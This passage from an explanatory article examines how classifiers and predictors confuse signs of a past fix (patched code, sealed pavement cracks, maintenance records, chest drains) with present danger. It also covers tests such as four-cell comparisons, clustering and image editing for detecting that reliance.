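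*Similar but Patched Code Considered Harmful* (2024) proposes filtering out these false alarms by checking a function's change history to see whether someone has already applied the fix. The filter removed 65.1 percent of the false alarms from four detection tools without discarding any correct alarms. The researchers then ran it on 1,081 software projects and collected 6,827 patched functions that resemble vulnerable code. Four deep-learning detectors performed poorly on these functions.

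The filter treats the history of a fix as evidence that code is safe. This evidence is stronger than the mere presence of checks, which a model may have learned to associate with safety, because the filter identifies a specific repair to a specific flaw. The filter can still be wrong if the repair was incomplete, since the change history doesn't show whether the repair worked.

### Is one function enough to go on?

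Critics of these tests argue that many functions can't be judged in isolation. If every part of a program that calls `save_name` already limits names to 16 bytes, the version without a check is safe in practice. Cichoń and Dmitruk accept that some of their pairs can't be judged from the function alone, and they did not measure how well human experts would do on them.

*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a real example. A function stored a message's length in a number type that was too small, so a long message made the program reserve too little memory. The patch changed the type. GPT-4o still called the patched function vulnerable, because it assumed that a request for memory might fail and that the function would then carry on. But a helper function elsewhere shuts the program down if the request fails. A human reviewer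 who hadn't seen that helper might have reported the same problem.

Their evaluation method, CORRECT, therefore supplies related code, such as helper functions and type definitions. They tested 13 models on 400 pairs. Given only the function, most models were 50 to 55 percent accurate. Under CORRECT, DeepSeek-R1 was 67 percent accurate and classified both versions correctly in 37 percent of pairs. The models flagged both versions as vulnerable in only about 10 percent of pairs.

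Besides adding context, Li and colleagues named the type of flaw in the prompt and marked the lines that might matter, which they had chosen using their knowledge of the real vulnerability. They also changed the scoring. If a model flagged a patched function because of some other supposed flaw, they did not count a false alarm, but told the model to disregard that flaw and try again, up to four times. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model understands a given patch, since the function may well have other faults. But a programmer using a detector would not have the marked lines, and would see all the alarms.

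The errors also shifted from false alarms to misses. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, its pair-correct rate, and the 10 percent of pairs in which it flagged both versions imply that it was scored as clearing both versions in about half of the pairs. These include pairs in which it flagged the vulnerable function for the wrong reason, which CORRECT counts as a miss.

Li and colleagues also read the explanations for some of the remaining false alarms. They chose patched functions on which DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with DeepSeek-V3, which isn't trained to reason at length. Of R1's 21 false alarms, 2 had explanations that ignored the patch, and the other 19 discussed it but wrongly concluded that it was inadequate. V3's explanations ignored the patch in 6 of 16 false alarms. The sample is small and written explanations can mislead, but the result suggests that a model with enough context can notice a patch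 and still fail at the harder step of working out what it does.

An agent that can explore a whole project and run its code can gather evidence that a classifier reading one function cannot. It can look up what calls `save_name`, compile both versions and send each a 500-byte name. If the old version crashes and the new one doesn't, the agent has evidence that the patch works, at least for that input.

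Using several agents is not enough by itself. According to Cichoń and Dmitruk, a team of four GPT-4o agents was pair-correct on 18.6 percent of 435 pairs from PrimeVul, within the range of single models. Another multi-agent system reached 64 percent on the same pairs by first writing down what the code was supposed to guarantee. With such a specification, the system can check whether each version of `save_name` ever writes more than 16 bytes, instead of judging whether it resembles code that is usually vulnerable.

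## What happens when roads and machines have been repaired?

Road crews fill cracks in asphalt with sealant to keep water out of the layers below. The sealant is usually black and laid in a strip up to a few centimetres wide. An open crack also looks dark in a photograph, because little light comes back out of the gap. Since a flat photograph doesn't record depth, both appear as long dark lines. Pavemetrics, a Canadian company that sells laser scanners for roads, says that sealed cracks look like very wide unsealed ones in camera-only inspection systems. Inspection systems often grade a crack's severity by its width, so they can rate a repaired crack as serious.

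Road agencies count sealed and unsealed cracks separately because sealing slows further damage. According to Pavemetrics, agencies often give sealed cracks a lower severity and track how they hold up, to decide when to reseal them. TxDOT's *Visual Pavement Condition Surveys* explains that surveyors in Texas record corrective action, such as the length of sealed cracks, along with visible damage. Sealed cracks are still classed as pavement damage in Chinese standards and a US federal manual, as Yang, Li and Ma (2022) point out in *An Efficient Method for Detecting Asphalt Pavement Cracks and Sealed Cracks*. If a detector doesn't distinguish sealed cracks from unsealed ones, an agency can't use it to work out how much sealing work remains.

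### Sealed cracks on a taxiway

Perri, Ketabdari and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Sealed Crack Labeling on Deep Learning Accuracy*, measured the confusion between sealed and open cracks on airport pavement. They took 160 drone photographs at three airports and cut and altered them to make more than 20,000 training images. They then trained three copies of YOLOv11, a standard network that outlines objects in pictures. They trained the first without any images of sealed cracks. For the second, they added 4,000 images in which sealed cracks appeared beside open ones but had no label, so the sealant counted as background. For the third, they added the same images with the sealed cracks labelled as a separate class.

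The test used ten areas of about 400 square metres each on an Italian taxiway that was more than 30 years old and had many sealed cracks. Inspectors measured the open cracks on site. In the area that Perri and colleagues describe in most detail, the inspectors found 111.7 metres of open cracks running along or across the taxiway.

| Sealed cracks in training | Reported as open cracks | Wrongly reported | Open cracks missed |
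|---|---|---|---|
| None | 132.7 m | 53.8 m | 32.8 m |
| Present, unlabelled | 102.0 m | 10.5 m | 20.2 m |
| Present, own label | 112.8 m | 10.2 m | 9.1 m |

Sealed cracks made up 41 percent of the crack length reported by the network trained without examples of sealant, and just over half of the length it reported for cracks running along the taxiway. The network's total crack length was only 19 percent too high, however, because it also missed many open cracks.

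This network mistook sealant for cracks because the two look alike, as a chest X-ray model may mistake a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung. It can't have learned that sealant and cracks go together, because its training images contained no sealant. Such an error is easier to correct than a learned shortcut. Adding pictures of sealed cracks as background removed about four fifths of the false alarms in this area.

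The separate label barely reduced false alarms further, but it more than halved the length of open cracks missed. Over all ten areas, the network with the separate label missed an average of 13 percent of the cracks along the taxiway, compared with 31 percent for the network that treated sealant as background. For cracks across the taxiway, the figures were 6 and 10 percent. One possible reason is that training a network to ignore dark lines of sealant also makes it less likely to detect open cracks, which are also dark lines, whereas a separate label gives it another way to classify the sealant.

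The abstract reports that the separate label cut error rates by 56.7 percent for cracks along the taxiway and 75.2 percent for cracks across it, and links this to fewer false alarms. Both figures refer to missed cracks. They also come from a comparison with a network trained on fewer images, none of which showed sealant, so the label may not account for all of the improvement.

Perri and colleagues then converted the results into the Pavement Condition Index, which runs from 0 for the worst pavement to 100 for the best. The network that had never seen sealant scored the ten areas an average of 1.8 points lower than the inspectors did. The difference was small because large errors offset each other, as the network counted sealed cracks as damage but missed open ones. The network that treated sealant as background also missed open cracks, but it had few false alarms to offset them, so it rated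 all ten areas too high, by an average of 2.7 points. The network with the separate label rated them an average of 0.8 points too high. An airport that checked only the index might therefore have preferred the network that mistook sealant for damage to the one that treated it as background, even though the second rarely made that mistake.

### Repairs are easier to detect than damage

Yang, Li and Ma labelled 10,400 images of a highway in Inner Mongolia, and about a third of their 202,840 labels marked sealed cracks. They trained 13 networks to detect both sealed and unsealed cracks, and all 13 were more accurate on the sealed ones. They suggest this is because sealed cracks have clearer features.

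*Deep Learning Based Automated Data Collection Technology for Coastal Highway Pavements* (Wang, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger contrast on a concrete highway south of Houston. The network's average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, was 0.97 to 0.98 for asphalt patches, which are repairs, but only 0.64 to 0.75 for cracks across the road and 0.24 to 0.27 for cracks along it. The researchers counted a detection as correct if it overlapped enough with the labelled area.

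Both studies gave repairs their own labels, so high scores on repairs mean the networks correctly identified them as repairs. If a dataset grouped patches and cracks into one "damage" class, the patches would inflate the overall score, as metal plates did for bone X-rays. Perri and colleagues measured how often a network labels a repair as an open crack, which the scores from these two studies don't show.

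Repair habits also vary by region. Wang and colleagues found plenty of sealed cracks on asphalt roads around Austin but almost none on the asphalt roads they surveyed in Louisiana and Mississippi. A network trained only on the Louisiana and Mississippi roads would be poorly prepared for sealant in Texas, like the taxiway network that was trained without any examples of it.

### Does depth solve the problem?

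A laser scanner on a survey vehicle can measure the height of the road surface as well as its brightness. In a depth image, an open crack is a dark line because it lies below the surface, while a sealed crack nearly disappears. Wang and colleagues note that sealant usually sits a few millimetres above the road. Depth data should therefore prevent most confusion between open and sealed cracks, and *Deep Learning for Crack Detection* (2025) reports that transport departments have widely adopted such scanners. The problem is more serious for surveys that rely on drones, phones or ordinary cameras.

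But an agency also needs to know where the sealed cracks are, and a depth image hardly shows them. Brightness isn't reliable either, because sealant ranges from black to shiny white. *Automated Detection of Sealed Cracks Using 2D and 3D Road Surface Data* (Laurent, Hébert and Talbot, 2025) describes a method that also uses texture. Sealant fills the small pores in asphalt as well as the crack, which leaves a smooth strip. The software looks for strips that are long and narrow, unusually smooth, and darker or lighter than the road around them.

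Three researchers at Pavemetrics, which makes the scanner, tested the new version on more than 100 stretches of road where an earlier version, using brightness alone, had failed. The new version found over 90 percent of the sealed cracks that the earlier version had missed, with fewer than 5 percent false positives. The researchers judged the results from images without checking the roads. Because they chose stretches where the earlier version had failed, the 90 percent figure doesn't describe performance on roads in general.

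The software can also miss old repairs, because the strip of sealant becomes rougher as it wears and chips. If the crack underneath hasn't reopened, it may then be left out of both counts, and the road would look as if it had never cracked there.

### Parts replaced before they fail

With machines, the sign of a fix is often an entry in a service log. Predictive maintenance uses these logs and sensor readings to forecast when a part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it first. If they do, the failure never enters the data. Statisticians call this censoring, because the record shows that the part lasted at least until it was replaced, but not how much longer it would have lasted.

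Suppose three bearings would fail after 6,000, 9,000 and 12,000 hours, an average of 9,000, but the factory replaces any bearing that reaches 8,000. The log contains one failure at 6,000 hours and two replacements at 8,000. An analyst who counts the replacements as failures gets an average life of 7,333 hours, and one who leaves the replacements out gets 6,000. Either way, the bearings seem to wear out sooner than they would, so the factory may start replacing them even earlier.

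Censoring can also make a warning sign look harmless. If mechanics replace every bearing that starts to vibrate, few vibrating bearings will fail in service. A model that treats those bearings as healthy could learn that vibration is harmless, just as the pneumonia model learned that asthma was.

*System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (Miller and Dubrawski, 2019) reviews many studies affected by such gaps. One used 19 years of inspection data on oil and gas equipment, but the researchers could not calculate the remaining life of most components because most had never failed. Many other studies avoid the problem by running parts on a test bench until they break. This gives complete lifetimes, but a model trained on them can't learn anything about repaired machines.

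Some studies use the repair itself as the label. One trained a model to predict maintenance tickets for cash machines. Another had neither sensor readings nor failure records, so it used past maintenance to forecast future maintenance. Such models may help a workshop plan its staffing, but they predict what mechanics will do, much as the first Epic model partly predicted when doctors would suspect sepsis.

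### A repair changes the machine by an unknown amount

A machine's wear is usually hidden, and sensors give only indirect evidence of it. Miller and Dubrawski point out that planning methods often assume a repair makes the machine as good as new. That may be reasonable for a single part that mechanics replace completely. But an engine with one new bearing still has its old valves and gaskets, and the repair may change how fast they wear.

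A repair makes it difficult to label data from before it. Suppose an engine has a lot of metal in its oil in month 9 and would fail in month 11 without a repair. Mechanics replace a bearing in month 10, and the engine runs until month 30. The log now pairs the month 9 oil sample with 21 more months of operation. A model trained on data from many such engines could learn not to treat metal in the oil as urgent.

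Readings taken after a repair are also hard to interpret, because the same history could come from an engine that is nearly new or one that is still close to failure. In a 2019 review, Miller and Dubrawski found little or no work on modelling how maintenance changes hidden wear. As a direction for research, they propose learning a numerical summary of each machine's condition from its history and estimating how each type of repair changes that summary. They did not test this approach in the review.

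### How servicing can predict failure while preventing it

Mechanics tend to give the most attention to the machines that worry them. In a hypothetical fleet of 2,000 pumps, half are sound and half have a faulty casting that doesn't appear in the service log. Every pump gets one service a year, and some get a second because they seem to be running badly. With only one service, 4 percent of sound pumps and 40 percent of faulty ones fail in the following year. A second service halves both risks.

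| Services last year | Sound pumps | Of these, failed | Faulty pumps | Of these, failed | All pumps that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 900 | 36 | 100 | 40 | 7.6% |
| Two | 100 | 2 | 900 | 180 | 18.2% |

Pumps with two services fail more than twice as often as pumps with one, even though the second service halves every pump's risk. A model given only the number of services would correctly predict failure rates of 18 percent for pumps with two services and 8 percent for pumps with one. But a manager who stopped the extra service because of those figures would cause 180 more failures among the faulty pumps alone. This is confounding by indication, and the casting corresponds to the illness in a medical study.

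The model also makes the two mistakes seen with chest drains. Suppose a mechanic replaces the casting of a pump that has had two services. The pump is now sound and its risk is 2 percent, but the model still predicts 18 percent because the log shows two services. The 100 faulty pumps that nobody singled out for extra attention get a score of 8 percent, although their real risk is 40 percent.

### What the mistakes cost

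False alarms on repaired assets waste money and can delay work on unrepaired ones. In the taxiway area described earlier, a crew following the report from the network trained without sealant would have gone back to 54 metres of sealed cracks and left 33 metres of open ones untouched. Perri and colleagues measured those lengths, but they didn't estimate what the errors would cost or track any maintenance decisions. They argue that a wrong condition index can lead to bad decisions.

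Their figures suggest that the effect on priorities may sometimes be small. All three networks gave their lowest ratings to the same four areas as the inspectors, so an airport that could afford to repair only four would have chosen the right ones with any of the networks. However, all ten areas were on one taxiway, where the sealing history was probably similar throughout. The order could change more across many roads. If one road has 20 metres of open cracks and 60 metres of sealed ones, and a neglected road has 50 metres of open cracks, a detector that counts every dark line will give the repaired road priority.

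Most claims about the costs for machines rest on argument rather than measurement. Miller and Dubrawski say researchers have given too little attention to the costs and benefits of predictive maintenance. The example they describe simulates a machine with one component and one way to fail, using hypothetical costs, so it can't show how much a real fleet loses when a model misreads its service history.

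## When is a past fix real evidence of present danger?

Repair history can be useful evidence of present danger because a fix shows that an item had the problem at least once, and whatever made it prone to the problem may still be there. The fix may also have been incomplete or have failed later. A model that rates repaired items as riskier than untouched ones can therefore be right.

### Problems that come back

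Even a drained lung can be evidence of present danger. *Do Intercostal Chest Drain Removal Strategies Impact the Risk of Pneumothorax Recurrence?* (Veale et al., 2026) reviewed 791 hospital cases in which doctors had drained a spontaneous pneumothorax, one not caused by injury. Within 30 days, 13 percent of the patients had another. Someone who has never had a pneumothorax is far less likely to get one in any given month.

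But 87 percent had no recurrence, so a classifier that flagged all of these patients on any one day that month would have been wrong at least 87 percent of the time. A 13 percent risk justifies a follow-up appointment but not a new drain. The tube had also been removed by then, so the useful evidence was in the patients' records and no longer on their X-rays.

Water mains are a stronger example. Syracuse, New York, has about 200 main breaks a year. In *Using Machine Learning to Assess the Risk of and Prevent Water Main Breaks*, Kumar, Rizvi and colleagues (2018) tried to predict which of the city's 5,263 blocks would have a break in the next three years. The city could afford to replace the mains under 52 blocks in that time, so they compared methods by what share of each one's 52 highest-risk blocks had a break.

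| How the 52 blocks were chosen | Blocks with a break within three years |
|---|---|
| At random | 8% |
| Oldest pipes | 10% |
| Most past breaks | 48% |
| Full model | 62% |

The full model also used features such as pipe diameter and soil type, but its most useful input was the number of breaks in the previous five years. The 48 percent applies to the 1 percent of blocks with the most breaks, so a single old repair is probably much weaker evidence.

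Crews in Syracuse usually repair a break by welding a piece of iron over the crack, which leaves the rest of a corroded pipe in the ground. A past repair is therefore evidence about that pipe and should stop counting once the city replaces it. Kumar and colleagues counted past breaks by block, so their model could attribute an old main's breaks to its replacement, although the installation year might partly correct for this.

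Laven (2024), in *Practical Application of Machine Learning to Water Pipe Failure Prediction*, found this kind of error in records from six utilities. At one utility, repair crews had noted a steel pipe at 17 breaks where the utility's records listed another material. Most of these breaks happened before the listed pipe was installed, which suggests that the utility had since replaced the steel pipe and that the old pipe's breaks were now attributed to its replacement.

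A repair may add to the danger. *Conceptual Water Main Failure Risk* (2024) describes the prevailing theory that a pipe's risk jumps after each break and then fades, and that each repair raises the risk permanently because the work weakens the pipe. The paper tests a model of the temporary jump that adds αe^(−γs) to the pipe's normal break rate for every past break, where *s* is the time since that break, α is the size of the jump and γ is how quickly it fades. The breaks clustered in time, but the paper concludes that including the jump may not be worth the extra resources.

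An older study, *Spatial and temporal groupings of water main pipe breakage in Winnipeg*, found that 22 percent of failures were within a metre of another failure, and 42 percent of those came within a day of the first. It suggests looking at how a leak and its repair change the surrounding ground. But a second failure recorded within a day could also mean that the repair failed immediately or that the same break was recorded twice.

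### Fixes that were incomplete

An incomplete software fix can leave part of the hazard in place. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples from widely used Python packages. An incomplete fix to PyYAML, which reads configuration files, later allowed attackers to run their own code. A memory overflow in Pillow, which handles images, also came from an incomplete fix. A flaw in Django, a framework for building websites, let specially written text tie up a server after incomplete fixes of earlier flaws.

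Between the first patch and the next, a detector that still flagged the affected code would have been right, even if a test set labelled the code safe. But three selected examples can't show how often patches are incomplete. They also don't justify flagging all patched code, because telling a bad patch from a good one takes evidence about the patch itself, such as whether an attack still works.

For ordinary bugs, a past fix is weak evidence of present danger. In *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction*, Shrikanth and Menzies (2019) compared the number of bug fixes a file had received before each release with the number it received in the following six months, across 37 open-source projects. The median rank correlation was 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both counts rank the files in the same order. They class this as weak support, and the correlation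 fell to 0.42 in large releases.

Even 0.49 is probably too high for a typical release, because it excludes releases in which the correlation was not statistically significant. The total number of changes to a file, whatever their purpose, had a similar correlation of 0.51, so past fixes may partly indicate that people work on the file a lot. The outcome was also a count of fixes, so a file whose bugs nobody fixed would have looked healthy.

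### Dangerous compared with what?

Whether a fix should raise or lower an estimate depends on three probabilities. Let *r* be the chance that a fixed case is dangerous now, *b* the chance for a case with no history of the problem, and *u* the chance for a case that had the problem and was left unfixed. Usually *b* < *r* < *u*, so a fixed case is riskier than one that never had the problem but less risky than one left unfixed, as with the New Zealand woman on blood pressure medication.

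The order can change. A new water main may be safer than an old one that has never broken, which puts *r* below *b*. If a repair does more harm than good, *r* is above *u*.

A model often can't make either comparison separately, because the cases without a sign of a fix include both those that never had the problem and those that had it but went untreated. If *q* is the share of untreated cases in this group, the group's average risk is (1 − *q*)*b* + *qu*. A sign of a fix predicts a higher risk than its absence only if *r* is above that average. When *b* is below *u*, *q* must therefore be below (*r* − *b*)/(*u* − *b*).

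Suppose, using invented numbers, that *b* is 5 percent, *r* is 20 percent and *u* is 80 percent for a collapsed lung. A treated patient is then four times as likely to have a collapsed lung now as a patient with no history of one, and a quarter as likely as an untreated patient. The tipping point for *q* is 15/75, or 20 percent.

| Setting | Untreated cases among patients without a drain (*q*) | Average risk without a drain | Risk with a drain (*r*) |
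|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 4% | 8% | 20% |
| Referral clinic | 40% | 35% | 20% |

A drain is a warning sign on the ward but a reassuring one in the clinic, which sees many untreated patients. A model trained on ward patients would therefore raise its risk estimate for clinic patients with drains when it should lower it, even though treatment works equally well in both places.

### Google's bug predictor

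Google built a tool that used past fixes as a warning. According to Lewis and Ou (2011), in *What's the problem?*, the first version ranked files by the number of bug-fixing changes made to them and listed the top 10 percent. It checked each bug against the company's bug database to exclude feature requests.

The method came from earlier research by Rahman and colleagues. According to *Defect Prediction Guided Search-Based Software Testing* (2021), they found that recently fixed files were likely to contain more bugs, and that simply counting these fixes worked about as well as a more complex method. Google's developers thought the list looked good, except for a few files that "used to be a problem, but we fixed them".

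Such a count can only go up, so repairing a file could never lower its score. Lewis and Ou therefore gave older fixes less weight, so a file that needed few fixes for a while would drop off the list. This helped with files repaired long ago, but it made the most recent repairs count the most.

In a simplified version of the score, each fix adds 1 point and loses half its value every month. A file with fixes from one, two and three months ago has 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875 points. If a programmer removes the file's last bug today, its score worsens to 1.875. If the programmer leaves the bug in, the score improves to 0.44 over the next month.

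Google displayed a warning on the listed files when developers reviewed changes to them. Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, found no identifiable change in the developers' behaviour. Peters (2013), in a review of the study, reports that the researchers attributed this to the lack of actionable messages. The tool met their other two requirements by making the reason for a warning obvious and favouring files causing trouble now.

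Google later switched the tool off. *Issues with Google's Bug Prediction Algorithm* (Boyter, 2015) quotes the original post's author, who explained that developers had found the warnings frustrating because they didn't indicate where the problem was and remained even after someone had fixed the code. The warnings' failure to respond to repairs was one of several complaints, and the study can't show how much it mattered.

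The result also isn't evidence that the predictions were wrong. The same author said that Rahman and colleagues' method had done well at finding bad code when developers reviewed its choices, and that some teams had used the reports to decide which code to restructure. He thought the method might work best in automated tools, for example to decide which tests to run first. If a repaired file stays near the top of the ranking there, the only harm is that its tests run earlier than they need to.

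Boyter points out another weakness in the score, which depends on how carefully teams label their changes. A disorganized team that doesn't label its bug fixes could keep its code off the list. Managers who used the list to judge performance would penalize teams for fixing bugs and labeling the fixes properly.

### Using history as a starting point

A usable rule is that a sign of a fix may set the prior, the estimate before anyone examines the item's present condition, but the verdict on that condition must be able to change when the condition does. In the invented example, a treated patient starts with a 20 percent risk, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose a clear scan is 20 times as likely with a sound lung as with a collapsed one. A clear scan then lowers the odds to 1 to 80, a risk of about 1 percent. For a patient with no history of pneumothorax, the same scan lowers the risk from 5 percent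 to about 0.3 percent. The treated patient's risk is still higher than the other patient's, but the scan has lowered it enough to change the verdict.

Google's score had no equivalent of the scan. It depended on a file's history of fixes, not on the code itself, so it would have been the same whether the latest fix had worked or failed.

Forecasts are different because an item can be sound now and still likely to fail later. Before removing a drain, doctors sometimes clamp it to see whether air builds up again. In the study of 791 cases, doctors found no leak in 234 patients using this test, but 35 of them (15 percent) had another pneumothorax within 30 days. A system could correctly report that a patient's lung was expanded and also warn of a 15 percent risk over the next month. If it combined the two in a single "pneumothorax" score, a doctor couldn't tell whether a high score meant the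 patient needed treatment today or a check-up next week.

Even when a model has the current evidence among its inputs, ordinary evidence won't change the verdict if the prior is too strong. In the pneumothorax collection where drains were much more common in positive films than in negative ones, the lung's appearance would have to favour a collapse more than 20 times as strongly in an undrained patient as in a drained one to outweigh the drain. A faint line at the edge of the lung may not be evidence that strong.

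## How can one test whether a model relies on signs of a fix?

A model that relies on chest drains can do well on an ordinary test set, so finding the error takes a test designed to detect it. The simplest one needs only a trained model and test cases labeled for both the hazard and the sign of the fix.

### The four-cell test

The tester sorts the cases into four groups by whether the hazard is present and whether the sign of a fix is present, takes an equal number from each group, and compares the model's scores across the groups. The table gives invented average scores for three pneumothorax models.

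| Model | Collapsed, drain | Collapsed, no drain | Sound, drain | Sound, no drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Models A and B both score drained collapses 0.3 higher than undrained ones, so a test that used only collapsed lungs could not distinguish them. On sound lungs, a drain also raises model A's score by 0.3, so A responds to the tube or to something that comes with it. A drain does not change model B's score on sound lungs, which suggests that the drained collapses are easier to detect, perhaps because they are larger. A drain lowers model C's score, so C could miss a collapse in a patient whose drain has failed.

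Average scores can hide an effect when they are close to 0 or 1. If a drain triples the model's odds of a collapse, a score of 0.5 rises to 0.75, but a score of 0.01 rises only to 0.03. Calculating the AUROC for undrained collapses against drained sound lungs as well helps, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Kina and Petersen combine the AUROCs on aligned and misaligned films in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either figure is low. Their ordinary network had AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.226, which give a simple average of 0.61 but a harmonic mean of 0.37.

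Using equal numbers of images per cell keeps the common cells from dominating the results, but it also makes the test set unlike any real hospital's patients, so overall accuracy on it does not predict performance in use. The rare cells are hard to fill. In CANDID-PTX, the collection used to test *RadEdit*, only 1 percent of images show a drain without a pneumothorax, and the test set had 16 of them. Kina and Petersen had 25 films per cell, few enough that a measured false alarm rate of 50 percent could be off by about 20 percentage points either way.

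Even a large four-cell test can't prove that the drain itself raises the score, because patients with a drain and a healthy lung often differ from others in other ways visible on the X-ray. For software, the paired test covers only two of the four cells: flawed code without the check and safe code with it. To cover the other two, a tester would have to add flawed functions with a useless check and safe functions that have no check because they never needed one.

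### Finding a sign nobody has thought of

The four-cell test works only if the tester already suspects a particular sign. Oakden-Rayner found the chest drain by reviewing a network's mistakes, but this method depends on the reviewer noticing a pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that such a review can miss rare but clinically important subgroups.

The researchers also searched automatically, using the list of numbers that a network makes from each image before it produces a score. They used a standard algorithm, k-means, to sort the pneumothorax films into two to five clusters with similar lists. From the clusters of more than 100 films, they selected a pair with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 17 percent of the films in the high-error cluster and 84 percent of those in the low-error one. Someone who looked at a sample from each would probably have noticed the difference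 in drains.

The same method failed on MURA, the collection of bone X-rays. The two clusters it selected had similar shares of metal hardware (29 and 26 percent) and worn joints (12 and 8 percent), even though the network was much better at recognizing hardware than worn joints. Worn joints made up 43 percent of the abnormal films, so most of them were probably in clusters that the method didn't select. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no shortcut. Clustering only the films that show the disease also can't reveal false alarms, so a tester should cluster the healthy ones too.

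Later methods need less information about the cases. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, grouped images using a separate pretrained image model and the classifier's own predictions, without labels or patient data. They added two artificial marks to chest X-rays and treated one as unrecorded. The method found subgroups whose differences in accuracy matched those caused by the unrecorded mark. On unaltered chest X-rays, it found groups with accuracy below 60 percent, while most groups were around 90 percent.

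In a collection of skin lesions, a method that groups images partly by a classifier's predictions found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the classifier was only 5 percent accurate. Nearly all the benign ones must have been false alarms. The low accuracy doesn't show that these lesions share a misleading feature, because such a method tends to put the classifier's alarms together, and most alarms are false anyway when a disease is rare.

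Written reports can help identify what a group of misread images has in common. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, compared the words that accompany misread images with those that accompany correctly read images of the same class. They trained pneumothorax classifiers on films in which tubes and other devices appeared mostly in patients without a pneumothorax, the reverse of the usual pattern. Words such as "tube" and "line" consistently stood out. The clusters were less pure, as 54 to 64 percent of the ten most typical images in a cluster belonged to the planted group, depending on the version of the method, compared with 47 percent of all misread images. In a separate test with deliberately wrong labels, only three of seven versions beat the equivalent baseline.

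A language model can help find signs that a classifier may rely on. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, split a chest X-ray network's internal activity into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated films with and without a pneumothorax. Claude Opus 5.5 then rated how likely each feature was to mark something other than the disease. It gave high ratings to 38, including features for chest drains, ECG leads, printed text and image borders. Claude had no drain labels, though its instructions did mention medical equipment. These 38 features are only candidates, and a four-cell test or an edit is still needed to establish whether the classifier's answer depends on them.

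With enough clusters, a model will appear to do badly on some by chance. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) therefore compared their clusters with random ones of the same size and mix of labels. AUROC varied up to nearly twice as much across the real clusters as across the random ones. They grouped X-rays by the balance of coarse and fine detail, which seems better suited to finding blur or scanner noise than tubes, but the random comparison works for any clustering method. When there are too many clusters to inspect, *CB-SLICE* (2026) ranks them so that reviewers start with those whose members are similar and share the same kind of error.

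### Changing only the sign or only the hazard

A tester can edit a film and compare the detector's scores on the original and the altered copy, which avoids confusing the effect of the edit with other differences between treated and untreated patients. Erasing or adding a drain should leave a good detector's pneumothorax score unchanged, while erasing the collapse and keeping the drain should lower it.

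*RadEdit* erased the pneumothorax and kept the drain in 628 films. A classifier that was right on 93.3 percent of the ordinary test films was right on only 17.9 percent of the edited ones and reported a pneumothorax in the rest. It probably relied on the drain, but a classifier that failed to respond to the erasure would give the same result. Erasing the drain as well would help to separate these explanations, since a drop in the score would then suggest that the classifier relies on the drain. A tester could also add a drain to one copy of an untreated patient's film and an ECG lead in the same place on another. If both raise the score, the model may be mistaking thin lines in general for the edge of a collapsed lung.

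An editing tool can learn the same shortcut as the classifier. *RadEdit* reports that another editor, LANCE, sometimes also removed the drain when told to remove a pneumothorax, because the two had occurred together in its training images. *RadEdit*'s own method prevents this by using one mask for the area to change and another for the area to keep. To check whether editing had damaged the images, *RadEdit* also tested a classifier trained on a different collection to outline both pneumothoraces and drains. Its accuracy fell only from 93.7 to 81.7 percent, so editing marks are unlikely to explain most of the first classifier's much larger drop.

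Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (November 2026) added a stricter control in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*. They tested nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that answer written questions about images. They erased lesions, such as polyps and tumours, from 219 medical images. They also made a control copy of each image, using the same tool to fill in an area of the same shape elsewhere and leaving the lesion intact.

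The models were right on 83 to 89 percent of the images that still contained the lesion, but they also reported a finding on 41 to 62 percent of the images that no longer contained it. When the researchers replaced the images in 183 of the cases with plain grey ones, no model reported a finding. The wording of the question alone therefore can't explain the answers, which must have depended on something left in the picture.

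In some cases the lesion was probably still visible. Two specialists, who didn't know which images were edited, judged that the finding was still present in 16 of 36 erasures. On the 20 they accepted, the models still reported it 43 percent of the time (confidence interval 32 to 56 percent). Some of the questions were also vague. On images with erased polyps, the models reported a finding 27 percent of the time when asked about polyps and 52 percent when asked only about abnormalities. "Yes" may have been correct for the vaguer question if the image showed another abnormality.

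The control copies address the opposite risk, that a model answers "absent" because it detects the editing. This could happen because the edits are detectable: a program trained to spot them separated the control copies from untouched images with an AUROC of 0.83. Gurram and colleagues therefore took the share of erased images on which a model answered "absent" or referred the case, and subtracted the same share for the control copies. A model scores 0 if it responds only to editing or always gives the same answer, and a perfect model scores 1. The nine models scored 0.27 to 0.47.

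The study didn't examine signs of treatment, so it doesn't show whether any of the persistent answers came from them. But the same design would work for a drain, with a control copy in which the tool fills in a tube-shaped strip of lung and leaves the drain in place.

Success on edited images may not carry over to real ones. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model on such edits, and it scored 0.76 on their measure. They then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, where each pair came from the same video and only one frame showed a polyp. On a similar measure it scored 0.24, the same as the model they had started from.

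### Cutting off the input when somebody acted

The usual test on patient records discards all data from after someone first acted on the problem. Suppose a sepsis model scores a patient at 0.2 on arrival, 0.4 once a nurse starts checking on her more often, 0.6 after a doctor orders a lactate test, and 0.9 after an order for a blood culture. Antibiotics follow an hour later. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the model caught the case if the cut-off is the antibiotic order, but missed it if the cut-off is the lactate order. Even the 0.4 may partly reflect the nurse's concern. In the Massachusetts test of Epic's second sepsis model, the result also depended on the cut-off, and Dutta and colleagues found a lower AUROC with only some of them.

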